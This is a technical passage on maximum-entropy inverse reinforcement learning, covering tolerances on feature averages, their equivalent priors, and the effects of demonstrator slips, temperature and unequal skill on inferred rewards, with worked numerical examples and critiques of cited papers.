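Let uᵢ = f̂ᵢ − E_p[fᵢ] be the gap for feature i. With multiplier θᵢ, the Lagrangian terms in uᵢ are uᵢ²/(2α) − θᵢuᵢ. Their minimum, at uᵢ = αθᵢ, is −αθᵢ²/2, so the dual is θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) − (α/2) Σ θᵢ². The gap is now proportional to the weight θᵢ, and the penalty rarely sets a weight to exactly zero.

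These derivations consider all distributions over trajectories, so they have the same problem with random outcomes as the 2008 formula. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) prove the corresponding result for causal entropy. They match discounted counts of how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and show that a convex penalty on the reward always amounts to a penalty on mismatched counts. With no penalty, the learner must reproduce the recorded counts exactly, so in a large environment it would never take an action that the sample happened to miss.

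Ho and Ermon also show that a hard limit on the overall size of the weights, like the one Abbeel and Ng used, is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the distance between the predicted and observed averages.

### The prior behind each penalty

Dudík and colleagues point out that the penalty in the dual corresponds to the negative logarithm of a prior. That prior depends on the number of trajectories, m. The log-likelihood is m(θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ)), so the dual must be multiplied by m to be read as a log posterior. The penalty Σ εᵢ|θᵢ| then becomes a log prior of −m Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. This is a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|θᵢ|/b) and scale b = 1/(mεᵢ).

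| Treatment of the gap between averages | Penalty on the weights | Prior on the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gap must be zero | None | Flat |
| Each gap is at most εᵢ | Σ εᵢ\|θᵢ\| | Laplace with scale 1/(mεᵢ) |
| Charge for the squared gap, divided by 2α | (α/2) Σ θᵢ² | Normal with variance 1/(mα) |
| Charge of B times the distance between averages | None up to size B, infinite beyond | Flat up to size B, zero beyond |

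The normal prior from the previous section had a variance of 1 and put θ at 1.08 for the twenty-day record. With twenty days, that variance gives α = 1/20 = 0.05, so the gap between the observed and predicted frequencies of A should be 0.05 × 1.08 = 0.054. The model predicted a frequency of about 0.746, which is 0.054 below the observed 0.8.

Because of the factor m, keeping the same tolerance as the record grows changes the prior. A tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a Laplace prior with a scale of 1 after 20 days but only 0.01 after 2,000. To keep the same prior, an observer must shrink the tolerance in proportion to 1/m, from 0.05 at 20 days to 0.0005 at 2,000.

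### A tolerance set by the length of the record

The usual way to set a tolerance is to ask how far a sample average is likely to stray from the long-run average. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for m independent values that all lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their average misses its expectation by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

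ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)].

The tolerance grows in proportion to the feature's range. To cover k features at once, the observer replaces 2/δ with 2k/δ, which widens each tolerance only modestly. Going from one feature to the 22 in the Pittsburgh study would widen each tolerance by 36%.

The table applies this formula with δ = 0.05 to increasingly long records in which the observed share of A stays at 0.8. The fifth column shows the weight for a person who picks A every day.

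| Days | Tolerance | Predicted share of A | θ when f̂ = 0.8 | θ when f̂ = 1 | Scale of the Laplace prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.830 | 0.165 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.704 | 0.866 | 2.242 | 0.052 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.770 | 1.206 | 3.464 | 0.016 |

After twenty days the observer infers no preference, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. It has to hold for any feature with values between 0 and 1, and it gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the chance that a fair coin produces a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4. The actual chance is 1.2%. The exact 95% interval for sixteen successes in twenty runs is 0.563 to 0.943, and matching its lower end gives a weight of 0.25. Even by the cautious standard of a 95% interval, then, the record fits a small preference for A better than no preference.

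The last column shows that the equivalent prior gets narrower as the record grows, so these tolerances cannot express a belief held in advance. The prior narrows because the tolerances shrink in proportion to 1/√m, more slowly than they would under a fixed prior. After 2,000 days, the inferred weight is about 73 times the scale of the equivalent prior. A Hoeffding tolerance is better understood as a bound on sampling error, combined with a decision to stay as close to q as that error allows.

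### Finite weights for perfect records

The fifth column also shows that a tolerance keeps the weights finite. For a person who never chooses B, the model now predicts A with probability 1 − ε, which a finite weight can produce. The weight still grows as the record gets longer, but slowly, because each additional day without B makes a hidden preference for B slightly less likely.

A short argument covers any number of features. Let p̂ stand for the observed frequency of each trajectory. When outcomes are certain, θ · f̂ − ln Z(θ) equals D(p̂‖q) − D(p̂‖p_θ), so it can never exceed D(p̂‖q). At θ = 0 the relaxed dual is zero, so at its maximum it is at least zero. It follows that

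Σ εᵢ|θᵢ| ≤ D(p̂‖q).

The right-hand side is finite if q gives some probability to everything the demonstrator did, so every feature with a positive tolerance gets a finite weight. For a perfect twenty-day record, D(p̂‖q) is ln 2, so θ can be at most 0.693/0.304 = 2.28. The driver who made no hard left turns in a small sample would now get a finite negative weight on them instead of minus infinity.

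If no policy can produce the observed average, a tolerance keeps the weight finite only if it is wide enough. For the gambler who won seven of ten fair bets, no policy satisfies the constraint if the tolerance is below 0.2, and the weight still diverges. The Hoeffding tolerance for ten bets is 0.429, so the inferred weight on winning is 0. A squared penalty always gives a finite weight because it never rules out a policy. But the weight depends on α, and a small α gives a large weight on winning even though the gambler was only lucky.

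### A guarantee for the relaxed model

Dudík and colleagues prove that if the tolerances are wide enough to cover the sampling error, the fitted model predicts nearly as well as the best model of the same form. Write f* for the demonstrator's long-run averages. Apart from a constant, the expected loss of p_θ on a new trajectory is L(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ · f*, and its average loss on the record is L̂(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ · f̂. If each observed average is within εᵢ of the long-run one, L and L̂ differ by at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. Let θ̂ be the weights that the relaxed method selects, and let θ′ be any other weights. Then

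L(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + Σ εᵢ|θ̂ᵢ| ≤ L̂(θ′) + Σ εᵢ|θ′ᵢ| ≤ L(θ′) + 2 Σ εᵢ|θ′ᵢ|.

The first and last steps use the bound on the difference between L and L̂, and the middle step holds because θ̂ minimises the penalised loss. With Hoeffding tolerances that cover all the features, the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every θ′ at once.

The theorem assumes that the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution and that the observer knows the range of each feature. The film viewer who is still discovering thrillers violates the first assumption, because her later choices depend on her earlier ones. The theorem does not assume that the demonstrator follows the exponential formula. If no weights describe the demonstrator well, the fitted model is still close to the best one that any weights can produce, but both are poor descriptions.

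Suppose the person's true long-run rate of choosing A is 0.8. After 200 days, the guarantee allows an excess loss of 2 × 0.096 × 1.386 = 0.266, but the model that predicts 0.704 has an actual excess loss of only 0.024. After 2,000 days, the guarantee has fallen to 0.084, about a third of its earlier value, while the actual excess loss has fallen to 0.0027, about a ninth of its earlier value.

The guarantee improves too slowly because it does not account for the curvature of the loss. The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so an error of size 1/√m in the averages raises it by only about 1/m. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/m for the causal-entropy method with a limit on the size of the weights and no tolerance on the averages. The result holds whether or not the model is correct, but it requires every change of weights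 to alter behaviour and the record to exceed a minimum length. That length grows as the least informative combination of features becomes harder to measure. For a driver with a few nearly redundant features, the slower guarantee may be the only one that applies.

### Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) brought tolerances into inverse reinforcement learning. Its q combines the environment's probabilities with a baseline policy. The method finds the distribution over trajectories closest to q, subject to each feature average being within εᵢ of the demonstrator's. The dual of this problem is the penalised one derived above.

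The method also avoids the need for a model of the environment, which the training loop normally uses to predict feature averages. Instead, the agent follows a known policy, and the method reweights the recorded trajectories to represent the ones that p_θ would produce. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each weight, so they cancel.

The paper recommends setting the thresholds with Hoeffding's bound, but it describes δ first as a confidence level and later as a limit on the probability of error. With twenty observations of a feature between 0 and 1, its formula gives a tolerance of 0.274 if δ is a confidence level of 0.95, and 0.036 if δ is an error probability of 0.05. The standard two-sided bound gives 0.304. For a feature that can change at every step, the observer multiplies the standard bound by the range of the feature's discounted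 total over the whole trajectory.

Tolerances on averages also limit how far the fitted distribution's return can be from the average return in the record. For any weights θ, the difference is |θ · (E_p[f] − f̂)|, which is at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. After 200 days in the running example, a true weight of 1.386 gives the record an average return of 1.109 and the fitted model 0.976. The difference of 0.133 equals the limit, 0.096 × 1.386. Boularias and colleagues state this limit for the expert's expected return, but the expert's long-run averages may differ from the recorded ones by as much as εᵢ, so the safe limit is twice as large. As they point out, none of this requires the expert to be optimal.

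The method was tested on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 combinations of position and velocity. Accelerating or braking succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for each step off the track. From ten demonstrations, the new method learned a reward close to the true one, and so did maximum entropy with a learned model of the car. That model was easy to learn because the possible next states were given, and only the probability that an action succeeds had to be estimated. Copying the expert's action in the nearest recorded state took about 100 demonstrations to do as well.

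The methods' results differed on a 50-by-50 grid, where a move succeeded 70% of the time and each trial began at a random place. Maximum entropy with a learned model did not learn that the goal was valuable, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. The new method came close to the expert's reward after ten demonstrations and ten exploratory trajectories. Boularias and colleagues attribute the failure to an inaccurate model of the grid, so the result supports doing without such a model but is not evidence that tolerances help.

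The paper never varies the tolerance or reports its size, so the experiments don't isolate its effect. On the racetrack, a feature that can be 0 or 1 at each of 40 steps has a discounted total between 0 and 33.1. For ten demonstrations, the standard 95% tolerance would be ±14.2. A tolerance that large would set every weight to zero unless the expert's average for some feature differed from the baseline's by more than 14.2. The learned reward was close to the true one, so the tolerances in the experiment were probably much smaller than the theory recommends.

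A third test used 290 features and ten successful demonstrations recorded from a person playing ball-in-a-cup. The learned reward led to policies that caught the ball every time after 1,000 sampled trajectories. Here too, success at the task does not show which of the 290 weights were right.

### No tolerance reverses a preference

A wide tolerance does not protect the observer against every kind of flaw in the demonstrations. However large an error in the record the observer allows for, the method can never infer that the reluctant smoker would rather not smoke. This follows from just two facts.

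The first is that θ = 0 is always available. There, the relaxed dual equals 0, because Z(0) is the sum of the probabilities in q, which is 1. The inferred weights θ̂ maximise the dual, so

θ̂ · f̂ − ln Z(θ̂) − Σ εᵢ|θ̂ᵢ| ≥ 0.

The other fact is that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Since Z(θ) is the average of exp(θ · f(τ)) under q, ln Z(θ) is at least θ · E_q[f]. Putting the two together gives

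θ̂ · f̂ ≥ θ̂ · E_q[f] + Σ εᵢ|θ̂ᵢ|.

The left-hand side is the demonstrations' average score under the inferred reward, and θ̂ · E_q[f] is the reference behaviour's. For any tolerance, the demonstrations score at least as high on average as the reference behaviour. They score strictly higher if any feature with a positive tolerance has a nonzero weight.

The same proof works for the squared penalty and for any other nonnegative penalty that is zero when the weights are zero. It also works for causal entropy, where the best achievable net reward replaces ln Z(θ). That net reward is at least what the demonstrator would get by following q.

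For the smoker, with an even split as the reference, widening the tolerance lowers the weight on smoking from 1.386 to 0, where it stays. The observer can become less sure that the person likes smoking, or even have no opinion, but no tolerance gives the weight its correct negative sign. With several correlated features, an individual weight can change sign as the tolerance widens, but the demonstrations' average total score cannot fall below the reference's.

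Given the inequality, the observer can infer a negative weight in only two ways, and both require information that the record does not contain. The observer can choose a different reference behaviour. If people with this smoker's addiction and no view about smoking would smoke on 90% of days, a record of smoking on 80% of days gives a weight of ln 4 − ln 9 = −0.811. Or the observer can use a prior that is not centred on zero. A normal prior with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a weight of −0.22 for the twenty-day record. But after 200 days with the same share of smoking, that prior gives a weight of 1.04, because the observer still treats each cigarette as evidence of a preference for smoking.

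### Uncertain averages and average targets

*Generalized Maximum Entropy*, by Cheeseman and Stutz, also starts from the problem that an average estimated from data is not exact, but it loosens the constraint differently. It describes the average with a probability distribution, whereas a tolerance lets the model's average differ from the estimate. Each possible value of the average has its own maximum-entropy solution, so uncertainty about the average becomes uncertainty about the solution.

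The worked example is a die with three faces, numbered 1 to 3. Given the mean roll, maximum entropy determines the probability of each face, so a change of variables converts a density for the mean into a density for each probability. As the sample grows, the density for the mean narrows to a point and the result approaches the ordinary maximum-entropy answer.

Jaynes had considered this approach and called it ad hoc. He preferred to treat the measured value as exact or to add a constraint on its variance. Cheeseman and Stutz reply that the variance of an estimated average describes the observer's knowledge rather than the die, so a constraint on the die's probabilities cannot express it.

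If A was chosen on 80% of 200 days, Cheeseman and Stutz's method might describe the long-run rate by a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.028. This gives a 95% range for θ of 1.07 to 1.78. The Hoeffding tolerance gave 0.866, which is below that range, because the tolerance method keeps the estimate as close to q as the uncertainty allows and so gives the weakest preference within the tolerance. Cheeseman and Stutz report the whole range without favouring weak preferences, which is more useful for the assistant deciding whether to ask a question first.

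Cheeseman and Stutz warn that both methods assume the observer has included every constraint that matters. For example, with a third option, C, their method would leave some uncertainty about how often the person avoids A but none about B and C being equally likely, however unevenly the person had chosen between them.

The observed average can also be uncertain because the observer had a poor view of the demonstrator. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) addresses this case with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating what the demonstrator probably did and refitting the model. In a test with causal entropy, this method handled noisy observations better. If the poor view distorts the observations in a consistent way, recording more trajectories would not remove the error, so a tolerance based only on their number would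 be too small.

Foley and Scharfenaker use "tolerance" in yet another sense. For each possible state x of a system, they define a residual g(x), the amount by which that state departs from a theory's prediction. Their approximate constraint sets the average squared residual equal to the tolerance s², so Σ p(x) g(x)² = s². They have in mind problems like fitting a straight line to data, where a residual of zero is the ideal and an exact constraint would require every point to fall on the line.

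They do not apply this to demonstrations, and doing so changes what the average means. Let the residual of a trajectory be f(τ) − f̂, the distance between its own feature total and the observed average. Maximising entropy with this constraint gives

p(τ) ∝ q(τ) exp(−λ(f(τ) − f̂)²),

where λ is the multiplier. The trajectory with the highest score is now one whose total equals the average, so the average has become a target.

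Suppose each trajectory is a working week, and the person chooses A on an average of 4 days out of 5. A linear reward that favours A gives the highest score to a week with 5 A-days. The squared residual is 1 for weeks with either 3 or 5 A-days, so the new formula gives them equal scores, both lower than the score for a week with 4. An observer would conclude that the person wants A in moderation. The table compares a person who chooses A independently each day with probability 0.8 with the distribution that this constraint selects when q is the distribution of five fair coin tosses. Both have an average squared residual of 0.8.

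| A-days in the week | Independent choices, 80% A | Constraint on squared residuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32.8% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 45.7% |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Average number | 4.00 | 3.44 |

The second distribution doesn't have the right average, because a limit on squared residuals restricts the spread and the average together without fixing either. The answer also depends on how the observer divides the record into trajectories. If each day is a separate trajectory, the squared residual is 0.04 for A and 0.64 for B, and the formula again favours A. A linear reward gives the same weight whether the observer counts by days or by weeks.

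### Choosing a tolerance

Hoeffding's bound needs only the range of each feature, so it is easy to use but often too cautious. Dudík and colleagues prove a version that uses the feature's observed variance, and they expect it to be more useful in practice. For a feature present in 1% of 2,000 trips, the variance-based bound gives a 95% tolerance of 0.014, compared with 0.030 from Hoeffding's. In their experiments, they simplify this by making each tolerance proportional to the feature's standard deviation divided by √m, with one tuning constant for all features.

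An observer can set that constant by fitting the model to part of the record and checking its predictions on the rest. This is a reasonable way to choose a forecasting model, but the observer can't use it to judge how strongly to trust the weights as a description of the demonstrator's values.

The shape of the allowed region matters as well as its size. When most features are irrelevant, Dudík and colleagues' guarantee for separate limits on each feature worsens only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. A guarantee for a single limit on the overall distance can worsen with the square root of the number of features. But separate limits ignore correlations between features. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead draws an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, narrow in directions where the demonstrations are informative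 and wide where they are not. The ellipsoid is reliable only after the observer has gathered enough information in every direction that the data can reveal. The amount required grows with the fourth power of the trajectory's length, although a much shorter initial period was enough in the paper's experiments.

A rule from a related problem sets α according to how good the reference behaviour is. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues, 2023) starts with an inaccurate simulator of an environment and adjusts it to agree with noisy averages from the real one. It uses the squared penalty, with the simulator in place of q. The analysis divides the error in the averages by the simulator's distance from the truth, measured as the square root of a relative entropy, and sets α to half the square of that ratio. A poorer simulator therefore gives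 a smaller α, and the observer should follow the averages more closely.

By analogy, the twenty-day record has a standard error of 0.089, and behaviour with an 80% share of A is √0.193 = 0.439 from an even split. The ratio is 0.204, α is 0.021, and the inferred weight is 1.23. Because the squared standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the rule corresponds to the same normal prior, with a standard deviation of 1.55, for a record of any length, and so avoids the shrinking prior of the Hoeffding tolerance. But the observer has to know how far the demonstrator departs from q, which is much of what the demonstrations were supposed to reveal, and in this example that distance, 0.439, came from the same twenty days.

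Foley and Scharfenaker advise giving an unknown tolerance its own prior and inferring it along with everything else. This carries over to the Laplace penalty, but the observer must average over the possible tolerances. Searching for the single most probable combination of θ and ε fails when all tolerances are equally plausible in advance. The Laplace density at θ = 0 is mε/2, which grows without limit as ε increases, so the search always ends with no preference (θ = 0) and an infinite tolerance. Averaging avoids this, but one weight provides very little information about the scale of the prior it came from. With 22 features, the spread of the weights gives some indication of the plausible scale. With the single feature of the twenty-day example, the answer depends mostly on the prior for ε.

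All these rules base the tolerance on sampling error, which shrinks as the record grows. If a demonstrator regularly falls short of the best return, or does not choose in the way the model assumes, that problem will remain after 2,000 days. An allowance for either must therefore be based on something other than the length of the record.

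## Random error and unequal skill

If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows the temperature, the likelihood already accounts for the demonstrator's mistakes, and more data bring the estimate of θ closer to its true value. Real demonstrators also make mistakes unrelated to what is at stake, and some are more skilled than others.

### Slips that ignore the stakes

A Boltzmann-rational person almost never makes a very bad mistake, because the probability of choosing an option falls exponentially with the value it gives up. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice matters a lot. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trains a system on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, therefore assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022)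 instead fits this rate to data and points out that the earlier paper gave no reason for the 10% figure.

Suppose the person in the twenty-day example chooses at random on a share s of days and is Boltzmann-rational on the rest. Then

P(A) = (1 − s) e^θ / (e^θ + 1) + s/2.

This probability is above one half exactly when θ is positive. With enough data, slips of this kind therefore make the inferred preference in a single repeated choice look weaker but never reverse it. With a slip rate of 10%, choosing A on 80% of days corresponds to θ = ln 5 ≈ 1.609, but an observer who ignores slips infers 1.386.

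A higher temperature would shrink all weights by the same factor, whereas slips shrink the weights on strong preferences most. The table assumes a slip rate of 10%.

| True θ | Share of A | θ inferred by ignoring slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.885 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.679 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.824 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.944 |

Slips therefore distort the ratios between weights as well as their scale. Here a preference ten times as strong as another looks only about three times as strong.

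One repeated choice can't reveal the slip rate. If a demonstrator picks the better option 80% of the time, the slip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, with θ rising from 1.386 to infinity as the rate rises. Easy choices are more informative. Perception researchers call slips lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a 5% lapse rate lowers the best achievable score on a two-option task from 100% to 97.5%, so the score on very easy trials gives an estimate of the rate. An observer could estimate a demonstrator's slip rate in the same way, from choices in which one option is obviously far better.

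### One slip near the top

In a sequence of choices, random errors can do more than make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose each trajectory is a climb of up to four moves, where A is stepping up and B is stepping off. Stepping off is harmless on any of the first three moves but causes a serious fall on the fourth. The climber wants to reach the top and hates falling. They intend A every time but act at random on 40% of moves, so they step off on 20%.

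The observer records two features, reaching the top and falling, and uses an even split at each move as the reference behaviour. Exact matching then gives these weights, where a harmless stop counts as 0.

| Outcome | Reference behaviour | Climber | Inferred weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 6.25% | 40.96% | 2.464 |
| Serious fall | 6.25% | 10.24% | 1.078 |
| Harmless stop | 87.50% | 48.80% | 0 |

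The observer concludes that the climber would rather fall from the top than stop safely near the ground. The climber falls more often than someone who moves at random, but only because a random mover seldom gets high enough to fall. More climbs would make the observer's estimate of the weight more precise, but it would still be wrong.

The model goes wrong because it assumes that errors become rarer as their consequences get worse. If falling had a weight of −10 and reaching the top had a weight of 2.464, a Boltzmann-rational climber would step off the last hold about once in 260,000 tries. This climber does so once in five, so the model assigns falling only a mild penalty. An observer who knew the slip rate would see that slips alone account for every fall and any strongly negative weight fits the record.

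The weight on falling also depends on the reference behaviour q. If q gives equal probability to each of the five possible climbs, the weight is −0.463. The sign is correct, but the size still implies that a serious fall is only a minor nuisance.

### Measuring the temperature

Most methods don't estimate how noisy the demonstrator is. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the temperature as known and describes this as a common convention. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating the noise is hard because β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a task whose reward the observer already knows.

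Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In the twenty-day example, the person could play a game in which one option pays 1 unit more than the other. If they pick the higher-paying option on 22 of 25 rounds, β is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and the weight on A is 1.386/2, or about 0.7. This assumes that the person cares about the game's payoffs as instructed and is equally careful in the game and in daily life.

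Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. An observer who overestimates β can become nearly certain of the wrong θ after a few unrepresentative choices, while one who underestimates it only takes longer to reach a conclusion. Suppose a person has θ = 1 and β = 0.5, and an observer considers θ = 1 and θ = −1 equally likely. The person will pick B on at least two of three days about a third of the time. If the person picks B twice and A once, an observer who uses the correct β gives θ = −1 a probability of 62%. One who assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3%, and one who assumes β = 0.1 gives it 52%.

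The paper's claim that a low β is always safe with a perfect chooser is too strong. The paper states that the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes, but the proof omits the likelihood's normalising factor. If θ could be 1 or 2, every choice of A would favour 2, even if the true value were 1.

In simulated gridworlds, calibrating β with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each worked almost as well as knowing its true value. When the feedback was very noisy, calibration worked much better than assuming β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and chose between pairs of trajectories. Calibration improved the rewards inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. One person may therefore need a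 different β for each kind of task.

### Pooling people of different skill

Suppose two people each record their choices for twenty days. One picks A on 19 days and the other on 13. Their combined records show A on 32 of 40 days, so exact matching again gives a weight of 1.386, although neither person behaves as that weight predicts.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show that with equal numbers of trajectories, the policy fitted to pooled data earns exactly the demonstrators' average return. This follows from matching the averages. It limits a learner that copies the fitted policy, but a planner that maximises the inferred reward can do better. In this example it would pick A every day and beat both people. (The paper adds that the demonstrators' average can't exceed the return of the maximum-entropy policy for the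 true reward. It can, if the demonstrators are less random than that policy.)

Their method gives each demonstrator i an inverse temperature βᵢ and a personal deviation bᵢ from the shared weights θ. In the one-choice example, the log-odds of choosing A are

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = βᵢ(θ + bᵢ).

The training loop raises or lowers the parameters according to the gap between each person's feature averages and the model's prediction for that person:

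- The gradient for θ is Σ βᵢ(f̂ᵢ − Eᵢ[f]), so less random demonstrators count for more.
- The gradient for bᵢ is βᵢ(f̂ᵢ − Eᵢ[f]), which involves only person i.
- The gradient for βᵢ is (θ + bᵢ) · (f̂ᵢ − Eᵢ[f]), so βᵢ falls when the model earns more than the person does under that person's own reward.

The true θ maximises the likelihood, but so do many other values, and Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee of recovering it. Once the deviations bᵢ have closed every gap, the gradient for θ is also zero, whatever the value of θ. For example, the shared reward could be zero, with each person's behaviour explained entirely by a private deviation.

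To prevent this, they penalise large deviations in their neural-network version. In the two-person example, such a penalty favours setting both deviations to zero and explaining the difference by temperature, which assumes that people who differ only in consistency want the same thing. In their gridworld tests, they fitted θ first and then adjusted the other parameters, so the result also depends on that order.

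In 121 gridworld settings, each with five simulated demonstrators, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method learned policies that earned 30.3% more on average than those learned by ordinary maximum entropy. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators acted consistently on mistaken rewards. The improvement was modest when the data included human play. After training on a mixture of simulated and human play of the video game Space Invaders, the method scored 910, against 755 for the same learner without the expertise model. The human players had averaged 1,801. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the gridworlds, so the other results measure only performance.

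### Low skill or weak preference

The log-odds of choosing A are 2.944 for the person who picked it on 19 days and 0.619 for the other. If both value A at 1, their inverse temperatures β are 2.944 and 0.619, and the second person is less skilled. If both have β = 1, they value A at 2.944 and 0.619, and the second person cares less about it. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* argues that economists' attempts to separate the two are misguided.

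An observer can separate low skill from a weak preference only by assuming that both people have the same reward, the same temperature, or the same value for something such as money. Suppose a payment is worth 1 unit to each of them, and the observer offers it to the less consistent person for choosing B. If that person then chooses A 50% of the time instead of 65%, the payment exactly cancels the preference, so A is worth 1 to them and β is 0.619, which indicates low skill. If they choose A 41% of the time, β is 1 and A is worth only 0.619, which indicates a weak preference.

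Even if everyone shares the same values, the observer still has to know who the skilled people are. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's record as a mixture of actions from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. Their method trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator took each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to sort actions into two groups, but this can't show which group came from the optimal policy. In the two-person example, the person who picks A more often could be the expert or the one who makes more mistakes. Pan and colleagues settle this by asking an expert about a few actions, and they found that one question worked about as well as five.

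The method also needs demonstrators whose skill differs and some actions that clearly belong to one group. With six simulated demonstrators whose share of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90%, it estimated the shares almost exactly. When the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, between 21% and 57% of the actions it initially labelled optimal were not, though later training corrected most of these errors. Pan and colleagues built the demonstrations by mixing two policies, as the model assumes, so the tests don't show how the method handles people who each make different mistakes.

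### Limits on lost return

Another approach needs no temperature. The observer sets an upper bound on the return each demonstrator loses and keeps every reward consistent with those bounds. The tolerance ε now applies to lost return instead of feature averages.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study a case in which one demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows a limit on how much reward each of the others loses. A racing team, for example, can watch professionals, test drivers and juniors. In the one-choice example, let the rewards for A and B be nonnegative and sum to 1, and let Δ be the reward for A minus the reward for B. An optimal person who always picks A shows only that Δ is between 0 and 1. If somebody else always picks B and loses at most 0.1 by doing so, Δ can't exceed 0.1, which is a tighter limit than the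 optimal person's choices could provide.

A weaker demonstrator adds no information if they act exactly like the expert, or if the stated limit is larger than any possible loss. A rare mistake narrows the set of possible rewards less than a frequent one. If the second person picks B on only 20% of days, the same limit of 0.1 allows Δ to be as high as 0.5. Narrowing the set also takes more data, because the observer has to estimate how the weaker demonstrators behave. In the worst case, the number of observations needed grows as their actions become more random.

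### Without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator. They describe demonstrator k by an occupancy dₖ, the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking each action in each state. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state–action pairs. A reward r belongs to the feasible set if, for every demonstrator k,

max_d r · d − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ,

where the maximum is over all policies' occupancies. The set is therefore the intersection of one set per demonstrator. The conditions are linear in r, so a standard linear-programming solver can search the set.

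For the original twenty-day record, the person loses 0.2Δ if A is better and 0.8|Δ| if B is better. If ε is 0, only Δ = 0 remains, as when the observer assumed perfect choices. If ε is 0.2, Δ can be anything from −0.25 to 1. For the person who picked A on 19 of 20 days, with a limit of 0.05, Δ can be no lower than −0.05/0.95 ≈ −0.053. The intersection of the two ranges therefore runs from −0.053 to 1, which still allows a slight preference for B but not a strong one.

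Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the set contains a reward under which the new demonstrator would lose more than their stated limit.

The set always contains a reward that is the same for every action, and this fits any behaviour, just as a zero reward does. To get a more useful reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy. With an even split as the baseline, this gives Δ = 1 in the example. The baseline has much the same role as the reference behaviour q in maximum entropy.

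### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure how far the feasible set is from the target rewards, which are those under which the truly optimal policy, with occupancy d*, is optimal. Their measure is the most that d* could fall short of optimal under any reward in the feasible set. Both theorems assume that the stated limits are valid, meaning that they exclude none of the target rewards.

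One theorem relies on demonstrators who are nearly optimal, individually or as a mixture. For any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancies, with the same weighted average ε of their limits,

largest loss of d* ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. The proof takes two steps. Under any feasible reward, the mixture loses at most ε. No reward exceeds 1, so replacing the mixture by d* changes the return by at most the distance between them. For the person who picked A on 19 of 20 days, the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and the theorem gives a limit of 0.15. The actual largest loss is 0.053.

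The other theorem is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover different parts of the task. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which d* loses more than δ. The theorem asks for a correct reward r′ and a demonstrator k who meet two conditions. Under r′, demonstrator k must lose nearly as much as the limit allows, within δ of εₖ. And the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k must be larger under r̃ than under r′. The loss of demonstrator k under r̃ is then

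(loss of d* under r̃) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) + (loss of dₖ under r′) > δ + 0 + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ.

This breaks the limit, so r̃ is not in the set. If every such r̃ has a matching r′ and k, no feasible reward makes d* lose more than δ.

The argument is valid, but its conditions are much harder to meet than they look. Consider a reward that is positive only for an action the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy gets zero reward, so it cannot outperform any other policy, whereas under a correct reward it never does worse than another policy. Its advantage therefore cannot be larger under this reward than under a correct one, and the theorem cannot exclude this reward. The theorem gives no guarantee for any δ smaller than the optimal policy's loss under such a reward. In a one-step choice that loss is 1, the largest possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

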